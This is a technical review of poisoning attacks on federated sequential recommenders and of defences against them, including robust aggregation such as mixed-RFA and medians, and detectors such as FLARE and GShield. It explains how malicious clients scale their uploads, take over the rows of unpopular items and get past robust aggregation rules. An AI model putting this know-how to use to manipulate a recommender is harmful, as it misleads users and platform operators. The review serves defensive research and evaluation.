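SASRec on Steam is the exception. Substitution and the attack loss put the target in the top 30 for 10% of users there, while the full attack does so for 83%. Neither part of the attack comes close to 83% alone. The 73-point difference is not a simple measure of the contrastive loss's contribution, because a modest increase in the target's score can put it in many users' top 30 at once if it was already just below the cut-off. The attacker also controlled only two clients in this test, and Qin and colleagues do not report repeated runs with other clients.

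The size of the contrastive loss's contribution is uncertain because the two versions report different results. For SASRec on MovieLens-1M, the loss adds 20 percentage points to ER@5 in the 2024 ablation and 40 in the 2025 one. But the 2025 ablation gives the full attack an ER@5 of 0.9701, while the main results in the same version give 0.6701 with the same share of clients, which would reduce the contribution to 10 points. For BERT4Rec on Steam, the 2025 ablation gives the full attack an ER@10 of 0.2492, while the main results still give 0.1492.

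In several of these pairs, such as 0.7661 and 0.5661, only the first decimal digit differs. Rerunning the experiment would almost certainly have changed the other digits too, so these look more like corrections or typing errors than new measurements. Qin and colleagues do not explain the differences. The main pattern is the same in both versions, but the exact gaps are unreliable.

### What substitution itself contributes

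The ablation does not show how much item substitution contributes to the attack, even though substitution is the attack's most distinctive part. One variant has both substitution and the attack loss and another has neither, but none applies the attack loss to an unaltered history.

The modified A-ra is the closest available comparison, since it presumably applies the same loss to each malicious client's real history. Qin and colleagues tested it with two to five times as many malicious clients as in the ablation. The table shows ER@30, for which both versions of the paper give the same figures.

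| Model and dataset | Modified A-ra | Substitution and attack loss |
|---|---|---|
| SASRec, MovieLens-1M | 0.3031 (6 clients) | 1 (3 clients) |
| SASRec, Steam | 0.1156 (4 clients) | 0.1010 (2 clients) |
| BERT4Rec, MovieLens-1M | 0.1930 (60 clients) | 1 (12 clients) |
| BERT4Rec, Steam | 0.1335 (about 38 clients) | 0.9997 (7 or 8 clients) |

If substitution were the only difference between the attacks, replacing a single item would have a large effect on SASRec on MovieLens-1M, where three clients with substitution reached every user and six without it reached fewer than a third. The effect would be much smaller on Steam, where two clients with substitution did about as well as four without it.

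Such a large effect on MovieLens-1M is hard to explain by replacing one film in an average history of 166, especially since a favourable history slightly reduces the gradient. The model may be very sensitive to the replaced film, or the changing replacements may spread the attack over many items. But the weight α may also have differed between the two attacks. A client that uploads a gradient ten times as large has roughly the effect of ten clients, and Qin and colleagues do not say whether they scaled both attacks' uploads in the same way. Running the attack loss on unaltered histories with the same clients and the same α would settle the question.

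## How much exposure the two-part attack gains, and at what cost

With six malicious clients on MovieLens-1M and four on Steam, the two-part attack put the target item in the top ten for more than 99% of eligible SASRec users. Explicit Boosting reached less than 2% with the same numbers of clients. The two-part attack needed far more malicious clients to reach the same exposure on BERT4Rec.

The table shows the results Qin and colleagues published in 2024 for both federated models without a defence. Figures in brackets are from the main results of the 2025 version, where these differ.

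| Model and dataset | Malicious clients | ER@5 | ER@10 | ER@20 | ER@30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, MovieLens-1M | 0.05% (3) | 0.9701 (0.6701) | 0.9851 (0.8951) | 1 | 1 |
| | 0.1% (6) | 0.9890 (0.8890) | 0.9981 | 1 | 1 |
| | 0.2% (12) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SASRec, Steam | 0.05% (2) | 0.0011 | 0.0117 | 0.2950 | 0.8311 |
| | 0.1% (4) | 0.9169 (0.7169) | 0.9997 | 1 | 1 |
| | 0.2% (7 or 8) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
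| BERT4Rec, MovieLens-1M | 0.1% (6) | 0.0007 | 0.0046 | 0.0396 | 0.1262 |
| | 0.2% (12) | 0.1152 | 0.4518 | 0.9767 | 1 |
| | 1% (60) | 0.9531 | 0.9872 | 1 | 1 |
| BERT4Rec, Steam | 0.1% (4) | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0059 | 0.2190 |
| | 0.2% (7 or 8) | 0.0059 | 0.1492 | 0.9379 | 1 |
| | 1% (about 38) | 0.9324 | 0.9892 | 1 | 1 |

### How exposure depends on the number of clients

On Steam, increasing the number of malicious clients from two to four raised SASRec's ER@10 from about 1%, the level expected by chance, to almost 100%. The jump was so steep partly because, with two malicious clients, the target already ranked between 21st and 30th for 54% of users. Adding two more moved it up by perhaps 20 places, which put it in the top 10 for nearly all users.

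BERT4Rec on Steam shows an intermediate stage, where the target ranked between 11th and 20th for 79% of users with seven or eight malicious clients. Such similar ranks across users suggest that the attack makes the target look generally popular instead of matching it to each user's recent choices.

Qin and colleagues write that their attack remains highly effective with half as many clients as the other attacks used. This is true on MovieLens-1M, where three clients were enough, but not on Steam, where two were too few.

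Qin and colleagues also plotted ER@5 during training, with 0.1% to 1% of clients malicious. With more malicious clients, exposure peaked sooner, and it declined little afterwards. By contrast, A-ra's exposure on NCF with six malicious clients had halved from its peak by the end of training. Thirty rounds may be too few for a similar decline to appear in Qin and colleagues' plots.

### Why BERT4Rec is harder to attack

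With 0.1% malicious clients, BERT4Rec's ER@10 was below the 1% expected by chance on both datasets. Qin and colleagues describe the model as almost unaffected at this level and write that an attacker needs 0.5% or even 1% of clients to have an impact. But in their results, 0.1% already raised ER@30 from zero without an attack to 0.13 on MovieLens-1M and 0.22 on Steam. With 0.2%, the target was in the top 20 for more than 90% of users.

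Even so, the difference between the models is large. On MovieLens-1M, BERT4Rec had a much lower ER@10 with twelve malicious clients than SASRec had with three.

Qin and colleagues attribute this to BERT4Rec's use of context from both sides, which they argue lets the model correct for a missing or wrong item in the input. They did not test this explanation, and it does not fit the attack well. Only the malicious clients have altered histories, so honest users' histories contain no false items for the model to correct. The attack reaches honest users through the shared embedding table and encoder. Error correction could at most weaken the effect of the item that each malicious client replaces. Even that is doubtful, because altering users' histories promoted the target slightly more on BERT4Rec than on SASRec in the centralised tests by Yue and colleagues.

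The models also differ in their activation functions and training tasks, as Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho (2021) point out in *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation*. Either difference could matter. One way to test the explanation would be to stop BERT4Rec from using later items, leave everything else unchanged and repeat the attack.

Short training is another possible cause. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) reports that the original BERT4Rec code needed up to 30 times its default amount of training to match its published results on MovieLens-1M. In the same centralised tests, the best version of BERT4Rec ranked the true next film in the top ten of the full catalogue for 28% of users. The federated BERT4Rec did so for only 12%, even with just 1,001 candidates to rank. A model that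 learns slowly from honest clients may also learn slowly from malicious ones, in which case longer training would make it easier to attack. However, the federated BERT4Rec was slightly more accurate than the federated SASRec on both datasets, so it was not obviously less well trained.

### The cost in accuracy

The next table shows how the attack changed the accuracy of each model, relative to the same model without an attack.

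| Model and dataset | Malicious clients | HR@10 | Change | NDCG@10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, MovieLens-1M | None | 0.1061 | | 0.0505 | |
| | 3 | 0.0969 | −9% | 0.0421 | −17% |
| | 6 | 0.0929 | −12% | 0.0372 | −26% |
| SASRec, Steam | None | 0.3141 | | 0.1546 | |
| | 2 | 0.3131 | 0% | 0.1623 | +5% |
| | 4 | 0.2944 | −6% | 0.1411 | −9% |
| BERT4Rec, MovieLens-1M | None | 0.1174 | | 0.0564 | |
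| | 12 | 0.1132 | −4% | 0.0554 | −2% |
| | 60 | 0.1058 | −10% | 0.0422 | −25% |
| BERT4Rec, Steam | None | 0.3293 | | 0.1697 | |
| | 7 or 8 | 0.3304 | 0% | 0.1699 | 0% |
| | About 38 | 0.3128 | −5% | 0.1417 | −16% |

For SASRec on MovieLens-1M, the 12% drop in HR@10 means the true next film appeared in the top ten for about 80 fewer of the 6,040 users. NDCG@10 fell by twice as much, so the film also ranked lower for many users who still had it in their top ten.

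Much of this loss may arise because the target takes up a place in the list. Suppose the true next films in the top ten are spread evenly over the ten places. If the target enters every list in first place, each of these films moves down one place and those in tenth place drop out. HR@10 then falls by 10% and NDCG@10 by 22%, which is close to the losses on MovieLens-1M. If the target enters in fourth place, HR@10 still falls by 10%, but NDCG@10 falls by only about 9%.

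This calculation assumes that the target is one of the candidates when the model ranks the held-back film. Qin and colleagues do not make clear whether it is, but the table is consistent with this assumption because accuracy hardly changed in the tests where the target seldom reached the top five. If the explanation is right, the attack does little other damage to the model, and an attacker could reduce the loss of accuracy by aiming for a lower place, as FedRecAttack does.

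An operator might notice the drop in accuracy on MovieLens-1M. SASRec's HR@10 fell to 0.0929 under the two-part attack, after staying between 0.1038 and 0.1061 without an attack and under the three weaker attacks. On Steam, the drop is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. SASRec's NDCG@10 fell 9% under the two-part attack, but it rose 12% under Random Attack, which promoted almost nothing there.

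A real operator would also have less information than an experimenter. If malicious clients take part from the first round, the operator has no clean model to compare against. The held-back items are on users' devices, so the operator would have to rely on clients to report their own accuracy, or on indirect signs such as clicks.

### What the shortened lists hide

A top-ten place in the shortened MovieLens-1M lists corresponds to roughly the top 37 of the full catalogue, so ER@5 is the published figure closest to a real top ten. If the target had the same rank in every user's full list, the 2024 ER@5 of 0.989 would put it about seventh or eighth, while the 2025 figure of 0.889 for the same test would put it about eleventh. The conflict between the two figures therefore affects whether a typical user would see the film among ten recommendations.

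Shortened lists can also change which of two models appears better. Dallmann and colleagues trained four sequential recommenders centrally and compared them on five datasets. On every dataset, ranking against 100 sampled items put the models in a different order than ranking against the full catalogue. On MovieLens-1M, for example, BERT4Rec had a slightly higher HR@10 than SASRec when the competing items were sampled by popularity (0.663 against 0.656), but a lower one with the full catalogue (0.160 against 0.185). Larger samples did not reliably restore the full-catalogue order.

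*Back to All-Entity Ranking* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that averaging over many random draws does not necessarily help either. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) reports that even the best estimates from ordinary samples are inaccurate for the top few places, which matter most to someone promoting an item.

This is unlikely to reverse the wide gap between the two-part attack and Explicit Boosting, but it means that small differences, such as those between Explicit Boosting and the modified A-ra, are not informative.

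The order of items within each history is uncertain too. *gSASRec* (2023) points out that MovieLens-1M records ratings, and people may not rate films in the order they watched them. A sequential model trained on this dataset partly learns the order in which people rate films. Qin and colleagues do not explain how they ordered the games in the Steam dataset.

### Conflicting figures and missing details

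Four of the attack's SASRec results differ between the 2024 version and the main results of the 2025 version, and all four are lower in 2025. Most differ only in the first decimal digit, as in the ablation, but 0.9851 became 0.8951, with its first two decimal digits swapped. The 2025 version still gives the older figures in its ablation, its comparison of the two models and its defence tests.

The largest conflict is in the results for three malicious clients on MovieLens-1M, where ER@5 is given as both 0.97 and 0.67. If the lower figure is right, about 1,800 fewer users would have the target item in their top five. Both figures are far above what the weaker attacks achieved with six clients, so the main finding holds either way, but the exact success rate remains uncertain.

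The accompanying text does not resolve the conflict. In the 2025 version, Qin and colleagues write that SASRec's exposure rate declines markedly under the attack, but their figures show it rising. They disclose using generative AI to refine the text of the experimental section and to help with the code, which might account for the wording but does not explain the changed numbers.

Neither version reports repeated runs, so it is unknown how much the results depend on which clients were randomly chosen to be malicious. The random choice of competitors probably matters less. Dallmann and colleagues repeated each sampled evaluation 20 times and found no variation in the first three decimal places.

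Qin and colleagues also do not state how they chose the target items or how many they used. The models ranked the targets very low before the attack, which makes its success more impressive, but if there was only one target, it could still have been unusually easy to promote.

Both versions link to the attack's code, but no independent replication appears to have been published. Nguyen et al. work on the same kind of system, but they don't cite the two-part attack or test their defence against it. In their system, the server draws a subset of clients in each round, and each client trains on its own data for a set number of passes before uploading. Running the two-part attack in that system would show whether its success depends on every malicious client taking part in every round.

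## Robust averaging of client updates

With ordinary averaging, four to six malicious clients were enough for the two-part attack to put the target item in the top ten for nearly every SASRec user. Averaging lets each client move the shared model in proportion to the size of its upload, so one defence is an aggregation rule that limits the effect of extreme uploads. Qin and colleagues proposed such a rule, mixed-RFA, alongside their attack. It appears to be the only robust aggregation rule with published results against a targeted attack on a federated sequential recommender.

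### Mean, median and geometric median

Suppose five clients each send one number. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a malicious client sends 50. The mean is 10.8, and it rises to 100.8 if the malicious client sends 500 instead. The median, or middle value, is 1.0 in both cases.

The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move its output arbitrarily far. A single client can do this to the mean, however many others take part, but an attacker needs half of the clients to do it to the median.

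A real upload contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, and there are two common ways to extend the median to it. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each number separately across all clients. ("Byzantine" describes participants that may send anything at all.) The geometric median instead treats each upload as a single point. It is the point *v* with the smallest total distance to all the uploads:

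$$\min_v \sum_{k} \alpha_k \lVert v - w_k\rVert$$

The geometric median of the client uploads is the vector v that minimizes Σ_k α_k‖v − w_k‖, where w_k is the upload from client *k* and α_k is its weight, usually the client's share of the training data. For single numbers with equal weights, this is the ordinary median. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) applies the geometric median to client updates and calls the method RFA. An attacker needs at least half of the total weight to move the geometric median arbitrarily far.

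The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median give very different results in a recommender, where each client updates only some of the items. Suppose three clients each update a different item by 1, so their uploads are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For each item, two of the three clients send zero, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the model does not change. The geometric median is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), the same as the mean.

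Now suppose the third client is malicious and sends 100 instead of 1. The table shows the result for its item.

| Rule | Client sends 1 | Client sends 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.33 | 33.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric median | 0.33 | 0.41 |

Under the geometric median, an attacker gains little by sending a larger update, but a malicious update of ordinary size still counts as much as an honest one. This matters for targeted attacks because an update that is unusual only in the target item's row may be no further from the other updates than an honest one is.

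### Computing the geometric median

No simple formula gives the geometric median, so Pillutla and colleagues approach it in steps. They start from an estimate *z* and give each upload a new weight, which is smaller the further the upload is from *z*:

$$\beta_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\max(\nu,\ \lVert z - w_k\rVert)}$$

The next estimate is the average of the uploads with these weights, and the procedure repeats. The tiny constant ν prevents division by zero when the estimate equals an upload.

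In the five-client example, the estimate can start at the mean of 10.8. The malicious value of 50 is about four times as far from the mean as each honest value, so it gets about a quarter of the weight of each honest value. The next three estimates are 3.88, 1.76 and 1.20, which approach the true median of 1.0.

Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five steps gave a good solution, and they used three in their experiments. Fixing the number of steps weakens the protection somewhat, because a more extreme value gives a worse starting point. If the malicious client sends 500, three steps from the mean bring the estimate only to 2.94.

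They chose this procedure because it works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see the sum of the uploads but no individual upload. Each step needs another secure average, so three steps triple the communication. Each client also has to calculate its own weight, and the method assumes that even malicious clients do so correctly. In Qin and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can change uploads at will and could presumably report a false weight too. The server could calculate the weights itself if it saw every upload, but clients would then lose the privacy that secure aggregation provides.

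### What the guarantees cover

For the exact geometric median, Pillutla and colleagues cite a classical bound. If malicious clients hold a share θ of the total weight, and θ is less than half, then for any reference point *z*

$$\lVert v - z\rVert \le \frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}\ \max_{k\ \text{honest}} \lVert w_k - z\rVert$$

With 0.1% malicious clients, the factor in front is about 2.002, so the result can be at most about twice as far from *z* as the most distant honest upload. This limits the damage, but the limit is high when honest users have very different tastes and their uploads are far apart.

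Yin and colleagues derive a limit on what any aggregation rule can achieve. For a broad class of well-behaved problems, the error in the learned parameters cannot be smaller than the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\left(a + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

where *a* is the malicious share of clients, *m* is the number of clients and *n* is the number of examples on each. With 0.1% malicious clients on the Steam dataset, *a* is 0.001 and 1/√m is about 0.016. By this measure, the effect of the attack would be small compared with the ordinary uncertainty from limited data. But the formula concerns the error over all parameters together, whereas a targeted attack can succeed by moving one item's row among thousands. It also assumes that every client's data come from the same distribution, which is untrue of people with different tastes.

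Pillutla and colleagues tested RFA on handwriting recognition and on predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. When malicious clients sent updates designed to reverse the average, ordinary averaging usually failed to converge, while RFA still worked. When clients instead trained on corrupted data, RFA outperformed ordinary averaging for a linear model but performed about the same for neural networks. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) later reported an attack on federated classifiers that gets past eight defences, including five robust aggregation rules, without the malicious clients communicating with each other.

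### Mixing the mean with the geometric median

Qin and colleagues write that the geometric median often makes recommendations much less accurate, because it may discard unusual but informative updates from users with diverse tastes. Mixed-RFA therefore combines it with the ordinary weighted average:

$$v = \lambda \sum_k \alpha_k w_k + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{GM}(w_1,\dots,w_m)$$

With λ set to 0.3, the server aggregates client updates by giving 30% of the weight to their mean and 70% to their geometric median (GM).

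In the five-client example with a malicious value of 50, this gives 0.3 × 10.8 + 0.7 × 1.0, or 3.94. If the malicious client sends 500, the result is 30.94. The geometric median stays at 1.0, but the mean grows with the malicious value, and 30% of that growth reaches the model. Including any fixed, nonzero share of the mean therefore reduces the breakdown point to that of the mean, so one client can move the result arbitrarily far.

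In practice, mixed-RFA makes the attack harder. Even if the geometric median removed the malicious uploads completely, 30% of their usual effect would remain, and the attacker could make up the difference by controlling 3.3 times as many clients or multiplying each upload by 3.3. The attacker does not need to know the aggregation rule, because malicious clients receive the updated model each round and can scale up their uploads until the target's score rises.

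Qin and colleagues do not state whether the server computes one geometric median for the whole upload or a separate one for each item's row, or how many steps it uses to compute them. Both details affect how well the defence should work. Clients upload gradients in the system that Qin and colleagues attack, but Pillutla and colleagues designed RFA to combine models that clients had trained for several steps, and they stress that this is very different from combining gradients.

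### Results against SASRec

The table shows exposure under the two-part attack, with and without mixed-RFA. The figures without a defence are those from 2024. A dash means no result was published.

| Dataset | Malicious clients | ER@5, no defence | ER@5, mixed-RFA | ER@10, no defence | ER@10, mixed-RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.05% (3) | 0.9701 | 0 | 0.9851 | 0 |
| | 0.1% (6) | 0.9890 | 0.3935 | 0.9981 | 0.8457 |
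| | 0.15% (9) | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| | 0.2% (12) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steam | 0.05% (2) | 0.0011 | 0 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| | 0.1% (4) | 0.9169 | 0.0578 | 0.9997 | 0.4391 |
| | 0.15% (5 or 6) | – | 0.7146 | – | 0.9877 |
| | 0.2% (7 or 8) | 1 | 0.9526 | 1 | 1 |

Mixed-RFA reduced ER@10 from 0.99 to zero against three malicious clients on MovieLens-1M. On Steam, two malicious clients had little effect on the top ten even without a defence, but mixed-RFA cut their ER@30 from 0.83 to 0.0005.

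With 0.1% malicious clients, the results for mixed-RFA are much less convincing. On MovieLens-1M, the target was still in the top ten for 85% of eligible users, and ER@20 was 0.9997, so the defence moved the target down by several places but left it near the top of almost every eligible user's list. It did better on Steam, where it more than halved ER@10. Qin and colleagues write in the 2024 version that mixed-RFA effectively mitigates the attack at this level, and in the 2025 version that it "successfully neutralizes" it, but the MovieLens-1M results don't support either claim.

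The defence failed on both datasets when 0.2% of clients were malicious. Additional results in the 2025 version show that it already failed at 0.15% on MovieLens-1M, where adding three malicious clients raised ER@5 from 0.39 to 1.

Mixed-RFA was more effective against Explicit Boosting and the modified A-ra. On MovieLens-1M, it kept both near zero even with twelve malicious clients. On Steam, the protection lasted only up to a point:

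| Attack on Steam | ER@20, 4 clients, no defence | ER@20, 7 or 8 clients, mixed-RFA | ER@30, 4 clients, no defence | ER@30, 7 or 8 clients, mixed-RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Boosting | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.1148 | 0.0991 |
| Modified A-ra | 0.0160 | 0.0149 | 0.1156 | 0.1058 |

On Steam, these attacks needed about twice as many clients to achieve the same results under mixed-RFA as without it. The two-part attack needed a smaller increase. Five or six clients under mixed-RFA did almost as well as four without it, and on MovieLens-1M, nine under mixed-RFA did slightly better than six without it. Where anyone can open new accounts, an increase of this size may not deter an attacker.

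Qin and colleagues published results only for λ = 0.3, and none for the geometric median alone, so the tests do not show whether a different mixture would have worked better. They also tested the defence only on SASRec. Their other comparison was with adversarial training, which barely reduced exposure except on Steam when only two clients attacked.

The most serious gap is that they report no accuracy figures for any of the defended models. They added the mean because they were concerned about accuracy, but doing so removes the geometric median's main guarantee. Without HR and NDCG under the mean, the geometric median and the mixture, readers can't tell whether this trade was reasonable. Readers also need accuracy figures to check whether an aggregation rule reduces exposure simply by slowing down all learning.

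### Few honest updates for unpopular items

Guarantees for robust rules usually assume that every client updates every parameter, but in a recommender, a client has useful gradients only for the items in its own training data. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* calls this sparse aggregation and examines its consequences for non-sequential recommenders.

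If the server includes the clients that send nothing for an item and counts their updates as zeros, the coordinate-wise median is zero for any item that fewer than half of clients update. With about 22 interactions for the average Steam game, almost no game would ever move. The paper therefore applies the aggregation rule to each item separately and includes only clients that have interacted with it:

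$$v_j^{t+1} = v_j^{t} - \eta\,\mathrm{AGR}\left(\{g_j^{\,i} : i \in U_j\}\right)$$

Here v_j^t is the embedding of item *j* in round *t*, g_j^i is the gradient for that item from client *i*, U_j is the set of users who have interacted with the item, and AGR is the aggregation rule, such as the median.

Taking the median for each item over only the clients that update it lets the model learn, but an item's protection then depends on how many honest clients update it. Malicious clients can claim to have interacted with any item, so they control an item's median once they outnumber the honest clients that update it, even if they are a tiny share of all clients.

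On Steam, an attacker with 5% of all clients controls 197 and can send 197 updates for any game. According to the paper, 97% of the games have fewer than 200 interactions. For a game with 100 honest players, the malicious clients would supply 66% of the updates, and a coordinate-wise median would return a malicious value. For an average game with 22 players, 23 malicious clients, or about 0.6% of all clients, would be enough to form a majority.

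The paper also gives a general formula. If the share of items with *x* interactions follows a power law, Cx^(−β), the rule has a breakdown point *b*, and *m* clients are malicious, the attacker can control at least

$$1 - \frac{C}{\beta-1}\left(\frac{1-b}{b}\,m\right)^{1-\beta}$$

of all items. In such a distribution, a few items are very popular and most have few interactions, so a small number of malicious clients can take over a large part of the catalogue.

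A targeted attacker has an easier task because it needs to affect only the target item, which is usually unpopular. Zhang and colleagues found existing defences ineffective against PIECK because the malicious gradients overwhelm the honest ones for an item that few people have chosen. Yan and colleagues report that their subgroup attack withstands mainstream defences. Both findings come from non-sequential systems.

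### Testing the majority problem

*Rethinking Byzantine Robustness* tests the problem with its own untargeted attack, also called Spattack, designed to stop the recommender from learning. In the strongest version, the attacker sees all honest gradients. For each item, the malicious clients add up the honest gradients, flip the sign of the sum and divide it among themselves. If the server takes the mean, the malicious and honest gradients cancel exactly.

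On MovieLens-100K, one malicious client among about 940 reduced the HR@10 of a federated matrix factorisation model from 0.405 to 0.100. The test ranked each held-back film against 100 others, so guessing would give 0.099. When the server used the median of the client updates instead, the same client reduced HR@10 only from 0.385 to 0.382.

The results change when the attacker controls more clients. The table shows HR@10 for the strongest version of the attack on the two larger datasets. The median's accuracy without an attack was calculated from the percentage losses in the paper.

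| Rule and dataset | No attack | 1% malicious | 3% malicious | 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, MovieLens-1M | 0.463 | 0.215 | 0.168 | 0.137 |
| Median, MovieLens-1M | About 0.46 | 0.442 | 0.084 | 0.092 |
| Mean, Steam | 0.693 | 0.128 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Median, Steam | About 0.51 | 0.232 | 0.079 | 0.057 |

On MovieLens-1M, the median protected well against 61 malicious clients but not at all against 186. When 3% or more of clients were malicious, it did worse than the mean on both datasets and worse than guessing. Under the mean, the malicious gradients cancel the honest ones and learning stops. Once malicious clients are the majority for an item, the median returns only their gradient, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

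The table also shows that a robust rule can reduce accuracy even without an attack. Using the median instead of the mean made almost no difference on MovieLens-1M, but it reduced HR@10 by about a quarter on Steam. Steam has far fewer interactions per game, so there is less honest data for estimating a reliable median. These figures come from a non-sequential model and a different kind of median, but they suggest that the missing accuracy figures for mixed-RFA could be important, especially on Steam.

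The strongest version of Spattack is unrealistic because it requires every other client's gradients, which a client normally cannot see. The paper therefore also tests malicious clients that all send the same random noise. With 5% malicious clients and median aggregation, this reduced HR@10 to 0.089 on MovieLens-1M and 0.055 on Steam. Hiding honest clients' gradients gives little protection once attackers outnumber honest clients for many items.

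In another version of the attack, each malicious client could update no more items than the most active honest client, which made malicious clients less conspicuous. This limit weakened the attack when fewer clients were malicious. On MovieLens-1M with median aggregation, HR@10 was 0.364 with 3% malicious clients but 0.090 with 5%. The limit would hardly affect a targeted attacker, who could send every malicious update to the same item.

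### What changes in a sequential model

In a sequential recommender, every client updates the sequence encoder in each round it joins, so six malicious clients among 6,040 are a tiny minority of those updating it. Each row of the item-embedding table may receive far fewer updates, so the same six clients could make up a much larger share. A robust rule should therefore protect the encoder much better than the embedding row of an unpopular target item.

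Protecting the encoder alone may not be enough. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness* also tests FedGNN, a federated recommender in which all clients update a shared neural network and some of the item embeddings. With 10% malicious clients, poisoning only the item embeddings made recommendations much worse. FedGNN is not a sequential model and the attack was untargeted, but SASRec also depends on its item embeddings to represent histories and score candidates.

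The number of honest updates for an item also depends on the training loss. The 197-client calculation counts only people who chose the game, but with binary cross-entropy, clients that sample the target as an unchosen item also update it. This could add more than 20 honest clients per round on Steam and 200 to 300 on MovieLens-1M. A median for the target's row would therefore easily withstand the four or six malicious clients in the SASRec tests, as long as every client takes part.

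That protection would also harm honest users who like unpopular items. Suppose three players of an obscure game each send an update that would raise one number in its row by 1, while 22 clients that sampled the game send updates that would lower it by 0.01. Without an attack, the mean raises the number by 0.11, but the median lowers it by 0.01. If four malicious clients join the three players, the median still lowers it by 0.01, so the attack fails. The players' interest has no effect either, because the median treats a small group of enthusiasts the same way as a small group of attackers. The attacker needs only 20 malicious clients to reverse the result, since the three honest players push the number in the same direction.

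Every client would update every item if clients trained on the whole catalogue, as they do with a softmax loss, or with binary cross-entropy when they use all unchosen items instead of a sample. Qin and colleagues' loss formula includes all unchosen items, but they do not state whether clients sampled from them in the experiments, so it is unclear how sparse the updates were. If every client updated every item, a handful of attackers could never be in the majority. But the median would then follow the clients who had not chosen an item whenever they outnumbered those who had, as they do for nearly every game on Steam.

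Drawing only some clients in each round has the opposite effect on security. If the server draws 60 clients on Steam and one is malicious, an average of about 0.35 honest clients would sample an obscure target. About 70% of the time, none would, and the malicious client would usually be the only one to update the target's row. Any rule that combines updates separately for each item, including the median, would then accept its update unchanged. On MovieLens-1M, where histories are longer, two or three honest clients would typically sample the target, so a malicious client would seldom be alone. Nobody has published a test of a targeted attack on a sequential recommender under these conditions.

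The system in Nguyen et al. draws a subset of clients each round. The paper describes its defence, FORTRESS, as a replacement for standard averaging that gives unreliable updates less weight, but the formula it gives is ordinary federated averaging, weighted by the number of interactions on each client. This step therefore has the same breakdown point as the mean. Any protection has to come from the other parts of FORTRESS, which adjust the item embeddings after averaging and change how clients train.

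## Detecting malicious clients and promoted items

Detection lets the server identify suspicious clients or items and exclude or restrict them, whereas robust averaging limits the effect of bad uploads without identifying who sent them. The server can look for uploads that differ from the others, clients whose uploads are inconsistent from round to round, or items that rise unusually fast in the recommendations.

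Nobody appears to have published a test of any detector against the two-part attack. Qin and colleagues tried only two defences, mixed-RFA and adversarial training. The evidence on detection comes from non-sequential federated recommenders, general federated learning and centralised sequential recommenders. One detector, UNION, has been tested on a federated SASRec, but only against untargeted attacks.

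### Rare attackers and unusual users

False alarms are a serious problem because malicious clients are rare. A detector that caught all six malicious clients in the SASRec tests on MovieLens-1M but also flagged 1% of honest clients would flag about 66 clients, about 60 of them honest.

These mistakes would mainly affect people with unusual tastes. Yu and colleagues made a two-dimensional plot of the gradients the server received in their federated experiments. The malicious gradients lay among most of the honest ones, while some honest clients looked like outliers. *FedAttack* exploits this overlap because its malicious clients behave somewhat like users with diverse interests. If a detector flags the same unusual person in every round, the model never learns from that person, and recommendations also get worse for others with similar tastes.

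### Comparing uploads with each other

The simplest signal is which parameters a client changes. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification Under Siege*, use it in FLARE, a detector for federated systems in which clients save bandwidth by sending only their largest changes. For every pair of clients, the server divides the number of parameters that both changed by the number that either changed. It then averages this overlap for each client and excludes anyone below

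$$0.6 \times \frac{J_{max}+J_{min}}{2}$$

where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest averages among the clients. If these are 0.10 and 0.02, the cut-off is 0.036.

Jin and colleagues found considerable overlap between clients training an image classifier, even when their data differed. Recommender clients overlap much less. If each Steam client updated 62 random games (31 for an average history and 31 sampled), two clients would share fewer than one game on average. Popular games raise the overlap for most people, so the rule would tend to exclude those who play obscure ones.

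Detection based on which item rows a client changes would probably miss the two-part attack. On MovieLens-1M, a malicious client that uploads its full gradient changes the rows of the target, about 166 films in its history and 100 random films. An honest client that samples one film outside its history for each film in it changes about 332 rows. The malicious client's history is almost entirely real, so its overlap with other users should look normal.

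FLARE also compares whether clients raise or lower each parameter, and looks for dense groups of similar clients. In a test with eight malicious clients among 20, the malicious ones resembled each other far more than the honest ones did. Clients promoting the same film would also make similar changes to its row, but so would real fans of an obscure film.

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) compares uploads with a record of past honest behaviour. In the first few rounds, which are assumed to contain no attackers, the server groups uploads by cosine similarity, takes the densest group as honest, and records the mean and variance of its similarity scores. In later rounds, it excludes uploads whose scores deviate significantly from this baseline.

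GShield was designed for label flipping, in which malicious clients relabel training examples from one class as another. On tabular and image data, it raised accuracy on the targeted class by 43% to 65%. These figures measure the repaired classifier, not the share of malicious clients that the server caught.

Both parts of GShield would be harder to apply to a recommender. Where anyone can register, an attacker may already be present in the supposedly safe rounds and become part of the baseline. The cut-off would remove about 140 honest MovieLens-1M clients per round if honest scores followed a normal distribution and the server excluded scores more than two standard deviations below the mean. GShield also removes uploads it classifies as low-quality, which could include those of people with short or unusual histories.

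### Recovering honest outliers

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, try to reduce such false alarms. Their server needs at least two clients that it knows to be honest. It proceeds as follows:

1. It reduces every upload to two numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the uploads vary most.
2. It uses the distance between two known honest clients to set a radius, and joins nearby uploads into clusters.
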